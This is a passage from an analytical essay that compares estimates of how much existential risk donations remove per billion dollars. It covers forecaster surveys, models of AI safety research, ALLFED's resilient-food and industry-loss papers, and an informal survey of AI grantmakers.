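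The gap is wider for some individual risks. A reader of the announcement compared the superforecasters' medians with Ord's figures.

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% (1,000 bp) | 0.38% (38 bp) |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% (333 bp) | 0.01% (1 bp) |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% (10 bp) | 0.074% (7.4 bp) |

Part of the difference arises because Ord also counts catastrophes that leave survivors without a future worth having, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 333 on pandemics. With the superforecasters' figure, the illustrative detection network above would reduce risk by 0.02 bp per billion dollars instead of 6.7. Ord also thinks engineered pandemics are 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics.

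Both groups' estimates may be unreliable. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. People who gave a high figure for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their answers reflect a general outlook as well as knowledge of each field.

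The wording of the question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on them, and even a thousandfold shift in their answers would be larger than the whole disagreement between the groups.

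Discussion during the tournament changed few participants' minds and did not close the gap. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A safety programme that removed 1% of the risk would lower it by 20 basis points on the concerned group's estimate and by 0.12 basis points on the sceptical group's.

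#### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

The institute also asked the participants many short-term questions, partly to find out whose long-term judgement deserves more trust. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all four measures, superforecasters gave the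 actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The important result for donors is that accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about extinction.

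The misses on AI are some reason to use a figure higher than the superforecasters' 0.38%, since one argument for a low figure was that powerful systems were far away. But they don't show how much higher, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think that extinction is unlikely to follow from it. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

Analysts often copy baseline figures from one another, including any errors. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, attributed a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety. One of its members pointed out that the group's figure was 25%. Correcting that figure would multiply the estimated benefit by 33. Hazem did not change the article, but now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

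Baselines get most of the attention, but they are only one of four factors. *A critique of The Precipice* criticises Ord for estimating the size of each risk carefully but hardly trying to estimate how much effort it takes to reduce it. Ord proposes spending on each risk in proportion to its size when nobody knows which is easier to reduce. A bottom-up model has to replace that rule with estimates of the other three factors, and these usually come from one analyst's judgement, without even a survey to support them.

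### Working down from a whole field

For AI safety research, Sempere avoids the long chain of factors. To model one researcher from the bottom up, an analyst would need the chance that the researcher's approach is sound, and then the chance that it prevents a catastrophe which others would not have prevented anyway. Few people have any feel for probabilities that small. The effect of the whole field is larger and easier to think about. Sempere estimates that and divides by the field's cost:

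cost per basis point = people × years × cost per person per year ÷ basis points removed

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed by the field so far | 0.01% (1 bp) | 2% (200 bp) |
| People in the field | 300 | 10,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 years | 7 years |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 |

In the middle of these ranges, 1,700 people working for 4.6 years at $102,000 a year would have cost about $800 million. If they removed 30 basis points of risk, that is $27 million per basis point, or 37 basis points per billion dollars.

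Combining the extremes of all four inputs gives a range from $315,000 to $10.5 billion per basis point. Sempere's published range is narrower, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, or 556 to 0.8 basis points per billion dollars. The narrower range is consistent with a simulation that draws each input at random many times, since all four rarely reach their extremes together.

#### Why the mean and the median differ

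The median of Sempere's results is $26.7 million per basis point. The mean is $93.8 billion, about 3,500 times as much.

This happens because cost per basis point divides by the risk removed. If a field that cost $800 million removed 30 basis points, each cost $27 million. If it removed a thousandth of a basis point, the cost per basis point was $800 billion. With four simulated results of the first kind and one of the second, the median is still $27 million, but the mean is $160 billion, nearly all of it from the one case in which the field achieved almost nothing.

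Sempere's mean is unstable. The standard deviation of the results is about $70 trillion per basis point, so a simulation with a million draws would have a standard error of about $70 billion, nearly as large as the mean. Sempere recommends beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for probabilities, and lognormal distributions, whose logarithms follow a bell curve, for quantities without an upper limit. Fitting these to the four ranges as 90% intervals gives a median close to the published one. But the fitted distributions put so much probability near zero risk reduction that the true mean cost is infinite, so the average would never converge, even in a longer simulation.

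Measuring risk reduction per dollar removes the problem. Sempere's results then have a mean of 0.136 bp per million dollars, or 136 bp per billion. Inverting the same model's mean cost of $93.8 billion per bp instead gives 0.011 bp per billion, which is lower by a factor of nearly 13,000.

To see which figure to use, suppose spending $100 million has an even chance of lowering risk by 1 or 100 basis points.

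| | Bad case | Good case | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per bp | $100 million | $1 million | $50.5 million |
| bp per billion dollars | 10 | 1,000 | 505 |

The expected reduction is 50.5 bp for $100 million, or 505 bp per billion dollars. Inverting the mean cost of $50.5 million per basis point would give only about 20 bp per billion. For any positive quantity that varies, the mean of the inverse is larger than the inverse of the mean, because small values have large inverses. A donor with a fixed sum who wants the greatest expected reduction in risk should therefore average basis points per dollar rather than dollars per basis point.

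The model's expected value is 136 bp per billion dollars. This is nearly four times the median because the simulated cases in which a small, cheap field removed a lot of risk raise the average.

#### How much the inputs can bear

Sempere estimated the most important input, the field's effect on risk, by ruling out values that were too low or too high. The effect had to be more than negligible, which suggested a minimum of 0.01%, and it was "definitely lower" than 5%, which suggested 2% as a reasonable maximum. The charity analysts at SoGive, who commissioned the work, suspected that the field had removed more risk than this, and that it had fewer people, higher costs per person and shorter careers than Sempere had assumed. All of these changes except the higher costs would make the research look more cost-effective.

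The model also needs a baseline risk, which it doesn't include. Suppose a donor accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% as the extinction risk that AI still poses. If the field had already removed 2 percentage points, the risk without it would have been 2.38%. A few thousand people would then have eliminated 84% of the danger, which is hard to believe. If the remaining risk is instead Ord's 10%, the same 2 points would be a sixth of the original risk, which is ambitious but conceivable. The upper end of Sempere's range is therefore plausible only to people who think the risk from AI is high.

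The size of the field is easier to check, but it changes quickly. Sempere cites an estimate of 100 to 800 full-time workers in 2022, and a commenter on *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the number at around 2,000 now. Sempere wrote the analysis several years before publishing it. The middle of its ranges implies a total cost of $800 million over the field's entire history, and donors are giving about twice that to AI safety in 2026 alone. If the field has by now cost $3 billion and removed the same 30 bp, its average falls to 10 bp per billion dollars.

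That is still an average over everything the field has done, and a new donation may buy much less. Sempere also leaves out any harm the research does. The original analysis uses the result as one of three thresholds for deciding what to fund.

### Estimates that no evidence can check

Thorstad objects to the inputs to these estimates, as well as to the value of risk reduction (see the previous section). In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad*, he describes what he calls regression to the inscrutable. People concerned about existential risk once worried about asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war. When researchers examined these dangers closely, each looked unlikely to cause extinction. People concerned about existential risk then turned to engineered pathogens and future AI, where there is much less to examine.

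Thorstad accepts that if existential risk is high, it must come from sources that are hard to study, because the others have been found to pose little risk. But he denies that anyone has independent evidence that existential risk is high. If we know that one of 50 sentences in a book is false and find that the first 49 are true, the last must be false. Without that prior knowledge, finding 49 true sentences is a reason to trust the fiftieth. Thorstad thinks the reassuring findings about asteroids and volcanoes should likewise have lowered estimates of the remaining risks.

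*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* gives a more sympathetic account of the same pattern. Researchers can test climate models against past temperatures, but they have nothing comparable for AI. If ten possible dangers each seem at first to have a 10% chance of being serious, good evidence would clear about nine of them. A danger that nobody can study stays at 10%, so it ends up among the most worrying even though everyone has reasoned correctly. Better evidence would probably reassure a donor, but the 10% already allows for that and needs no further discount.

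The two accounts differ over whether learning that one danger is small should lower our estimate of another. If people gave each danger a 10% probability for unrelated reasons, finding that the asteroid risk is low is no evidence about AI. If their estimates came from a shared habit of imagining the worst, each false alarm is a reason to lower the others. The tournament provides some evidence of a shared habit, since people who feared one risk tended to fear the others. But the physics that makes large asteroid impacts rare has no bearing on whether engineers can control a machine more capable than themselves. Some reduction in the estimate of AI risk seems fair, but far less than the several orders of magnitude needed to make it negligible.

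Thorstad also thinks the forecasts are mostly noise. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, and nothing shows that their skill extends to forecasts about the end of the century. The institute's finding that short-term accuracy doesn't predict beliefs about extinction fits this view. He also objects that averaging widely scattered forecasts of a tiny risk inflates it, but this argument is weaker because it applies to the mean, and the tournament's headline figures are medians. If 99 people say 0.001% and one says 50%, the mean is about 0.5% but the median is still 0.001%.

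In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad discusses people who respond to such doubts by giving a claim a small probability, say 1%, and arguing that the stakes are large enough for it to matter anyway. He calls these "manufactured probabilities". One could describe an unlimited number of strange futures, and most of them must have probabilities far below 1% because they exclude one another. Requiring several such claims to hold together also lowers the probability quickly: three independent claims at 1% each have a joint probability of one in a million. In a bottom-up model, an analyst who enters 1% for every factor that nobody can estimate may greatly overestimate each one, but the product will still look cautious.

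#### The guesses inside an unquantified choice

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in the comments that people start from different ideas of what is plausible. Thorstad finds it implausible that humanity will reach lasting safety, while Chappell finds it implausible to be so sure that it won't. He argues that neither can put the whole burden of proof on the other. Declining to give a number doesn't help, because in practice it gives the matter zero weight, when people often know that some positive figure is closer to the truth.

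Chappell's *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade offs* argues at length for quantifying trade-offs. One reader objected that critics of quantification rarely refuse to consider something, and more often point to how earlier attempts at precision turned out. In *Good Judgment with Numbers*, Chappell (2024) argues that donors should take numbers into account when making judgements, rather than follow a formula.

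Thorstad also defended cost-effectiveness analysis in *The value of cost-effectiveness analysis* (2023), and he regrets that effective altruists now use it less. But he rejects using a single precise probability where the evidence can't support one. He points to the alternatives that governments and oil companies use when they plan 50 or 100 years ahead, such as ranges of probabilities, written scenarios, and methods for finding a choice that works tolerably under many assumptions.

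Chappell is right that a choice made without numbers still contains guesses. Suppose a donor can buy respirators that lower risk by 5 bp per billion dollars (an illustrative figure) but gives $10 million to an AI safety laboratory instead. If the donor wants to reduce existential risk as much as possible, they are implicitly betting that the laboratory will lower it by at least 0.05 bp. Thorstad's ranges are enough to examine this bet, because the donor only has to judge whether the laboratory will achieve that minimum. The laboratory would have to remove 0.005% of the risk from AI if that risk is 1,000 bp, as Ord estimates, or 0.13% if it is 38 bp, as the superforecasters estimate. A donor who finds both percentages believable can fund the laboratory without deciding which estimate is right, but for one who finds only the smaller believable, the choice depends on how large the risk from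 AI is.

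## Comparing work on different risks

A donor choosing between respirators and an AI safety laboratory needs an estimate for each in the same unit. Few researchers have published such comparisons. The most detailed come from a group around David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how people could eat after a global catastrophe. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety research with preparation for a worldwide loss of electricity. A companion paper compared AI safety research with foods that could feed people through a nuclear winter. The group chose AI safety as the benchmark because many people consider AI the largest existential risk, so anything that does more good per dollar than AI safety research should deserve money too.

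### Preparing for the loss of industry

An extreme solar storm, a cyber attack on many power grids or nuclear weapons exploded high in the atmosphere could cut off electricity across the world. Industry would stop, and stored food would last a few months. Denkenberger and colleagues think this is unlikely to cause extinction directly. But they fear that cities and governments would collapse and that survivors might never rebuild, partly because earlier generations have used up the easily mined fuels and minerals.

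Protecting the world's electrical grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $100 billion, while the preparations described in the paper would cost about $30 million. About $5 million of that would pay for a shortwave radio network of ten large stations and 4,000 receivers with backup power, which would put 80% of the world's people within about 40 km of a receiver. The rest would pay for response plans and tested instructions for treating water, making hand tools and hitching animals to cars.

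The group used two models to estimate the benefit. Model 1 mostly combines Denkenberger's own inputs with a poll of the audience at a talk at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Model 2 uses inputs from Anders Sandberg, who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. These are the models' mean values for a worldwide loss of industry.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1's advantage |
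|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.3% | 0.09% | 3.3 times |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 | 1.25 times |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% | 2.3 times |
| Share of that loss the preparation averts | 40% | 3% | 13 times |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million | 1.7 times |

In Model 1, multiplying the first four rows gives 0.48% of humanity's potential. If losing 1% of that potential counts as 100 bp of existential risk, the preparation reduces existential risk by 48 bp, or 1,600 bp per billion dollars. The same calculation for Model 2 gives 0.38 bp, or 7.6 bp per billion dollars. Both figures are conversions from the mean inputs, not published results.

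The two models differ most in how much of the damage the preparation would avert. Model 1's 40% comes from the poll, in which people chose ranges such as "10% to 100%" for how much potential would be lost, first with current preparation and then after another $30 million. The researchers counted every answer in that top range as 30%. A donor can't learn much about a radio network from an average of such coarse answers.

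Model 1 also counts smaller disasters that stop a tenth of the world's industry, which roughly doubles the estimated benefit. It assumes such a disaster would reduce humanity's potential by 13%, a figure taken from a survey about food shortages. Sandberg's range for the same input was 0.001% to 0.1%, so these disasters have little effect on Model 2's results.

### The AI safety estimate

Both models use the same estimate for AI safety, which the group adapted from earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. The companion paper, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), lists the estimate's inputs. The calculation below uses mean values.

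1. One method multiplies a total existential risk of 16% by AI's share of it, 26%, and another puts the AI risk directly at 8%. With two-thirds of the weight on the first method, the AI risk is about 5.4%.
2. By the time dangerous systems arrive, 500 people will be working on safety. Doubling their work would avert another 3% of the risk, and the first extra researcher would contribute 1.4 times the average.
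3. Each researcher who joins now adds 2.3 people to the eventual field.
4. A researcher's whole career costs $6 million.

One more researcher therefore lowers existential risk by 5.4% × (3% ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3, or about 0.1 bp. Converting from the means again gives 17 bp per billion dollars. This figure leaves out the pay of the additional people in the third step, which the group acknowledges may make AI safety look more cost-effective than it is.

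The result is not unusually low. The top-down estimate in the previous section had a median of 37 bp per billion dollars and a mean of 136.

### What the simulations found

The group entered each input as a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculated the result for 32,000 random draws from those ranges.

| | Share of humanity's potential per dollar (5th to 95th percentile) | Converted to bp per billion dollars |
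|---|---|---|
| Industry preparation, Model 1 | 4×10⁻¹³ to 3×10⁻⁹ | 4 to 30,000 |
| Industry preparation, Model 2 | 1×10⁻¹³ to 8×10⁻¹² | 1 to 80 |
| AI safety, after $3 billion of spending | 8×10⁻¹⁵ to 5×10⁻¹² | 0.08 to 50 |

The industry rows are averages over the whole programme. To find the value of the next dollar, the group assumed logarithmic returns, which make marginal cost-effectiveness inversely proportional to the total already spent. Less than $100,000 had gone directly into this work, so the next dollar was worth 50 to 70 times the average, and the last dollar about a sixth of the average. In the next table, "ratio" is the mean cost-effectiveness of industry preparation divided by that of AI safety, and "confidence" is the share of draws in which industry preparation was more cost-effective.

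| Dollar spent on industry preparation | Model 1: ratio | Model 1: confidence | Model 2: ratio | Model 2: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| Average dollar | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Last dollar | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

The two models' ratios for the next dollar differ by a factor of 250, but the confidence that industry preparation is more cost-effective than AI safety is nearly the same in both. That confidence depends on the size of the lead relative to the uncertainty in the estimates. When lognormal distributions are fitted to the published ranges, Model 1's median for the next dollar spent on preparation is 3.9 orders of magnitude above its median for AI safety, and the gap has a standard deviation of 1.45 orders. In Model 2, the lead is only 2.5 orders, but the standard deviation is also smaller, at 1.03. Preparation is therefore 2.7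 standard deviations ahead in Model 1 and 2.4 in Model 2, and either lead gives a confidence above 99%.

A programme that is very likely to be more cost-effective than another can still have a lower expected benefit. For the average dollar in Model 2, industry preparation beats AI safety in 76% of the draws, but its mean cost-effectiveness is only a fifth of AI safety's. Suppose one programme always achieves 10 bp per billion dollars, while another achieves 1 bp four times out of five and 100 bp otherwise. The first does better 80% of the time, but the second averages 20.8 bp.

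The group trusts the confidence figures more than the ratios because a few extreme draws can dominate a mean. Its AI safety mean looks inflated. The published ratios imply a mean of around 100 bp per billion dollars, but a lognormal curve fitted to the published range has a mean of 14. One likely cause is the number of future researchers, which follows a normal distribution with a 90% range of 90 to 1,000. Unless the simulation cuts that distribution off, about 2% of draws give a negative number of researchers. Others give a number close to zero, which makes each new researcher look enormously valuable. The ratios may therefore understate the case for industry preparation by a factor of eight or ten.

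#### How much money the result supports

If returns are logarithmic, the published ratios can also be used to calculate when a donor should stop. In Model 2, the next dollar is initially 20 times as cost-effective as one spent on AI safety, so the advantage disappears once total spending reaches 20 times $100,000, or about $2 million. Correcting the AI safety mean would raise this to about $16 million. In Model 1, the advantage lasts until about $500 million even without the correction. Both models therefore support the same first few grants, but they support very different total budgets. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, the forum version of the paper, adds that AI safety is the more important problem and should receive more money in total.

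The value of even the first grants depends on the assumption about returns. If a half-built radio network is useless, the first $100,000 achieves little and the average becomes the relevant figure. Model 2's published ratios then favour AI safety by five to one. The group answers that some very cheap steps should come first, such as collecting instructions for making farm tools and giving them to governments and to people who own protected radios. That seems right for the first few hundred thousand dollars, though instructions alone would reach few people.

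The group had to set seven of Model 1's inputs, or four of Model 2's, to the pessimistic ends of their ranges before AI safety became more cost-effective than the next dollar spent on the preparation. This test is weaker than it sounds, because the ends of the ranges are also guesses. If the preparation averted 0.15% of the damage instead of Sandberg's 3%, that alone would remove its twentyfold lead in Model 2.

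### Food for a nuclear winter

The companion paper applies the same method to a war between the United States and Russia whose smoke blocks the sun for years. Resilient foods are foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, protein from bacteria that digest natural gas, and sugar from plant fibre. The money would pay for research, pilot plants and plans to expand production quickly. The first model uses Denkenberger's inputs and a survey of researchers, and the second uses Sandberg's inputs.

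| Mean input | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years the work stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 30% | 20% |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |
| Result, converted from these means | 1,900 bp per billion dollars | 1,300 bp per billion dollars |

In the survey model, the average dollar spent on resilient foods was 20 times as cost-effective as spending on AI safety, with 92% confidence. In Sandberg's model, it was 10 times as cost-effective, with 97% confidence. For the next dollar spent, the ratios were 400 in the survey model and 100 in Sandberg's.

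The two results are close partly by coincidence. The survey's respondents expected war to do six times as much lasting damage as Sandberg expected, but he expected the research to stay useful nearly four times as long and to cost half as much. His inputs would give about 350 bp per billion dollars with the survey model's 20-year horizon.

A separate forum analysis, *increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks*, values complete worldwide protection against such shocks at about 37 bp. Gaining 30% of that value for $80 million would amount to 140 bp per billion dollars, which is far below the paper's estimates but still eight times the 17 bp for AI safety.

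### The people behind the numbers

ALLFED would benefit if donors accepted these conclusions, and three of the four authors are associated with it. ALLFED also ran the survey, and only eight of the 32 researchers it contacted replied, including four ALLFED affiliates and two of the paper's authors. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that ALLFED members probably overestimate both the lasting damage from nuclear war and the benefit of resilient foods.

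The effect of this bias is hard to isolate. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, put the loss of potential from a nuclear war at 30%, closer to the survey's 42% than to Sandberg's 7%. For the loss of industry, the most optimistic figure came from a conference audience rather than from ALLFED, but the audience had just heard a presentation on the subject, and people who attend one may already be sympathetic. Rerunning the model without the affiliates' survey answers would be an easy test.

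The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, chose *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for its first evaluation. david_reinstein (2023), in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, introduces the reviewers as Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst; Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement; and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist. Bates gave the paper 40 out of 100 overall, Janzwood 65 and Hanea 80. Janzwood, a former colleague of Sandberg's, thought the conflict of interest was normal, because people who know a subject well enough to model it usually work on it.

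Bates was more critical of the evidence, writing that Sandberg's model is in effect another survey with one respondent, who is also an author. The group replied that Sandberg had not seen the other model's inputs. Bates also objected to using AI safety as the benchmark, because a low enough estimate of its cost-effectiveness would make a mediocre food programme look excellent. He wanted a comparison with doing nothing, since companies might develop resilient foods for profit without donations if the foods would be cheap enough to feed poor people during a 10% food shortage.

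His most damaging objection is to the cost. He found it absurd that about $86 million could avert some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. As he read the model, that sum buys an invention, which somehow reaches survivors through intact supply chains. The group conceded that its figure was probably too low and now thinks the cost is higher, though its reply gives no new number. If the true cost were ten times higher, the average dollar would be twice as cost-effective as AI safety in the survey model and only equal to it in Sandberg's.

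Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this paper. The group replied that it had wanted to attract new money to resilient foods, not to take any from AI safety.

### A larger AI field and a shorter horizon

Neither comparison seems to have been fully updated since 2022, and the AI safety inputs are badly out of date. The foods paper puts AI safety funding at about $10 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone committed 35 times that in August 2026. The field also has around 2,000 people, while the model assumes 500 by the time dangerous systems arrive. In the model, each new researcher is a quarter as valuable in a field four times as large, which lowers the estimate from 17 to about 4 bp per billion dollars.

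However, replacing the model's starting risk of 5.4% with Ord's 10% raises the estimate to 8 bp, and using the concerned forecasters' 20% raises it to 16 bp, close to its original value. The model's least certain input is still the share of the risk that doubling the work would avert, which ranges from 0.1% to 10%.

Faster AI progress would also reduce the value of resilient foods, since advanced AI would cut short their usefulness by either destroying humanity or providing far better technology, as Denkenberger and colleagues point out. If it arrived five years after the preparation was complete (an illustrative figure), the work would be useful for a quarter as long as the survey model assumes and a fifteenth as long as Sandberg's assumes. The estimates would fall to about 470 and 90 bp per billion dollars. If the work also cost ten times as much, they would be 47 and 9, which is too close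 to the 4 to 16 for AI safety to support a ranking.

Denkenberger drew a different conclusion in August 2026, in a comment on Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). He argued that the world should build resilience well before advanced AI arrives, because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher close to that point. If so, the few remaining years could matter more than the many later years included in the models. He gave no figures, but the annual chance of nuclear war would have to rise from 0.6% to 2.4% in the survey model, and from 0.5% to 7.5% in Sandberg's, to make up for a horizon of only five years.

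A fourfold rise is believable if governments come to think that a rival's AI will soon leave them defenceless, but a fifteenfold rise sustained for five years is much less believable. The argument also favours slow work that has to start before a crisis to finish in time. Denkenberger's examples are growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. The original models leave all this out because they treat the risks from AI and from war as independent.

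### A ranking that depends on the units

Analysts have also tried to compare work on institutions with work on particular risks. One landscape analysis covered efforts to improve decisions at powerful institutions, including the Executive Office of the US President. Its summary suggested that spending $100 million a year for ten years could lower existential risk by about one percentage point, or 100 basis points for $1 billion.

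Because the underlying model covered a century, one reader took the $100 million to be a yearly cost for each institution. Ten institutions would then cost $100 billion over the century, and the same reduction would come to 1 bp per billion dollars. The analysts replied that they had modeled a single payment of $100 million per institution and counted its effects over 100 years. The yearly figure in the summary was for a funder who moved from one institution to the next. The correct figure was therefore 100 bp per billion dollars.

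For the President's office, the model gives a reduction of 13.5 bp after subtracting what would have happened anyway. The cost assumption alone can reverse how this ranks against AI safety, which achieves 17 bp per billion dollars. The figure for the President's office is 135 bp per billion dollars if the reduction costs $100 million, but 1.35 bp if it costs $10 billion.

The correct reading may not be believable either, because it implies that one payment of $100 million could halve the existential risk linked to the White House, with 40% of that improvement happening even without the payment. By comparison, Carol N expects spending on the 2026 US elections alone to reach $20 billion. The analysts built the model mainly to compare institutions with one another and urged great caution about the absolute numbers.

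Denkenberger's group made a smaller error in its reply to the Unjournal reviews. It gave the median result for resilient foods as 2×10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's potential per dollar, "or 500 basis points per $billion". The first figure equals 2,000 basis points per billion dollars. Both kinds of error are easy to catch when an estimate includes the total cost, the total reduction in risk and the years each one covers.

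## Ranking by expert judgement and intermediate results

A donor who distrusts every estimate of existential risk can still rank interventions without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Experts can say how much of one thing they would give up for another, and analysts can count results that come sooner, such as research or new laws. But to compare these trade-offs and counts with estimates in basis points of existential risk, the donor has to convert them, which brings back much of the uncertainty.

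### Exchange rates from experts

In relative-value elicitation, an analyst asks people how many units of A they would accept for one unit of B, and uses the answers to put all the options on a single scale. Suppose someone says a new think tank is worth four journalists and a journalist is worth three fellowship places. The think tank should then be worth twelve fellowship places, so if they say five when asked directly, at least one of the three answers is wrong.

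Sempere thinks this captures people's intuitions, but the process is slow and outsiders can't easily see the reasoning behind the answers. Economists who study discrete choices give people the easier task of picking between two options, such as two houses. From many of these choices, they infer how much bigger windows are worth.

For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in making grants, for exchange rates. He removed 11 of the 61 responses, mostly because the respondents failed a comprehension question. The unit was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, of average quality for the programme. The median answer valued $1 million in the hands of a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values at eight such researchers, or $125,000 each.

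Readers of the results worked out ratios between the median answers, and those ratios are enough to reconstruct part of the scale.

| Item | Worth in researchers | At $125,000 per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI policy worker | 0.7 | $88,000 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| Good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| Extraordinary AI policy worker | 15 | $1.9 million |
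| 5-point improvement in a big company's safety orientation | 20 | $2.5 million |
| 5-point improvement in US AI policy | 65 | $8.1 million |

Alexander recommended the results only as a very rough starting point. Separating policy from technical respondents, or giving more weight to those he trusted, changed the results little. One reader found that respondents who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, and the same was true of outreach and technical research. The reader took this as a sign that the answers were meaningful, though it could also show that people favour whole categories of work.

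A less obvious problem with the dollar column is that multiplying two medians can give a figure that hardly anyone believes. Here is an example with three invented respondents.

| Respondent | US policy improvement, in researchers | Value of a researcher | US policy improvement, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Second | 65 | $1 million | $65 million |
| Third | 500 | $125,000 | $62.5 million |
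| Median | 65 | $125,000 | $62.5 million |

Multiplying the first two medians gives $8.1 million, but two of the three would pay more than $60 million. Alexander's respondents may have valued policy far more or far less than the published medians suggest.

#### The price of better US policy

One reader called the results "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy". The United States can make binding rules for all the leading AI developers and for much of their hardware supply, so the reader thought that a 5% improvement in its AI policy must be worth much more than $8.1 million. Another reader partly defended the figure, because the best AI think tanks ask for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seem influential. If a grantmaker can buy the improvement for about $8 million, then the money is worth as much as the improvement, however important policy is. A third reader asked how these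 think tanks were influential, and the defence depends on the answer.

People also read the 5% in different ways. One reader took it as a relative increase in the US government's competence on AI risk, and thought that competence was so close to zero that a few dozen good video explainers could raise it by 5%. The forum copy of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* quotes the survey's definition, which is a shift in the centre of the range of possible US policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile, with each respondent deciding what counts as good policy. If policy quality follows a bell curve, that is about an eighth of a standard deviation. After seeing the definition, the same reader still leaned towards the video explainers, expecting little difference between policies at those two percentiles.

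The AI safety model from the previous section allows a rough check. In that model, one more researcher lowers existential risk by about 0.1 bp, so sixty-five would lower it by 6.5 bp. If improving US policy by five percentiles does the same, and every percentile counts equally, going from the worst US policy to the best would lower risk by 130 bp, about a quarter of the model's 5.4% AI risk. But after adjusting the model for today's larger field, each researcher contributes a quarter as much, and the same change in policy would remove only 6% of the risk. That is implausibly little for the government with the most power over AI developers, so the objection looks right unless researchers achieve much more than the model assumes.

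#### What one more researcher costs

A commenter who works on MATS wrote that $100,000, Alexander's rounded value for a researcher, was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. An extra place would therefore cost $20,000 to $25,000. This gap between value and cost could mean that MATS is badly underfunded.

Another commenter replied that the gap doesn't show this, though they thought MATS probably should get more money. Most participants have already spent dozens to hundreds of hours reading about the subject, or have taken part in other programmes that somebody paid for. The last person admitted is likely to be weaker than the average participant, although the two commenters disagreed about how much weaker. Some participants would also have become safety researchers without MATS.

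Suppose earlier programmes spent $20,000 on each participant, an extra participant is worth 80% of an average one, and half would have entered the field without MATS. These figures are illustrative. With a place at $22,500, one additional researcher of average quality costs

($22,500 + $20,000) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) ≈ $106,000

and the gap has disappeared.

Training is also a small part of the cost of research. If each researcher reduces risk by 0.1 bp and costs $125,000 to train, funding training would reduce risk by 800 bp per billion dollars. The model behind the 0.1 bp estimate gives only 17 bp per billion, because it includes the $6 million cost of a researcher's whole career. The higher figure applies to a donor who funds training only if someone else pays the salaries.

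Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since 2024, and its dollar values are probably out of date. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold since then. If the number of good researchers has grown more slowly than funding, each researcher should now be worth more in dollars.

### Counting research instead of risk

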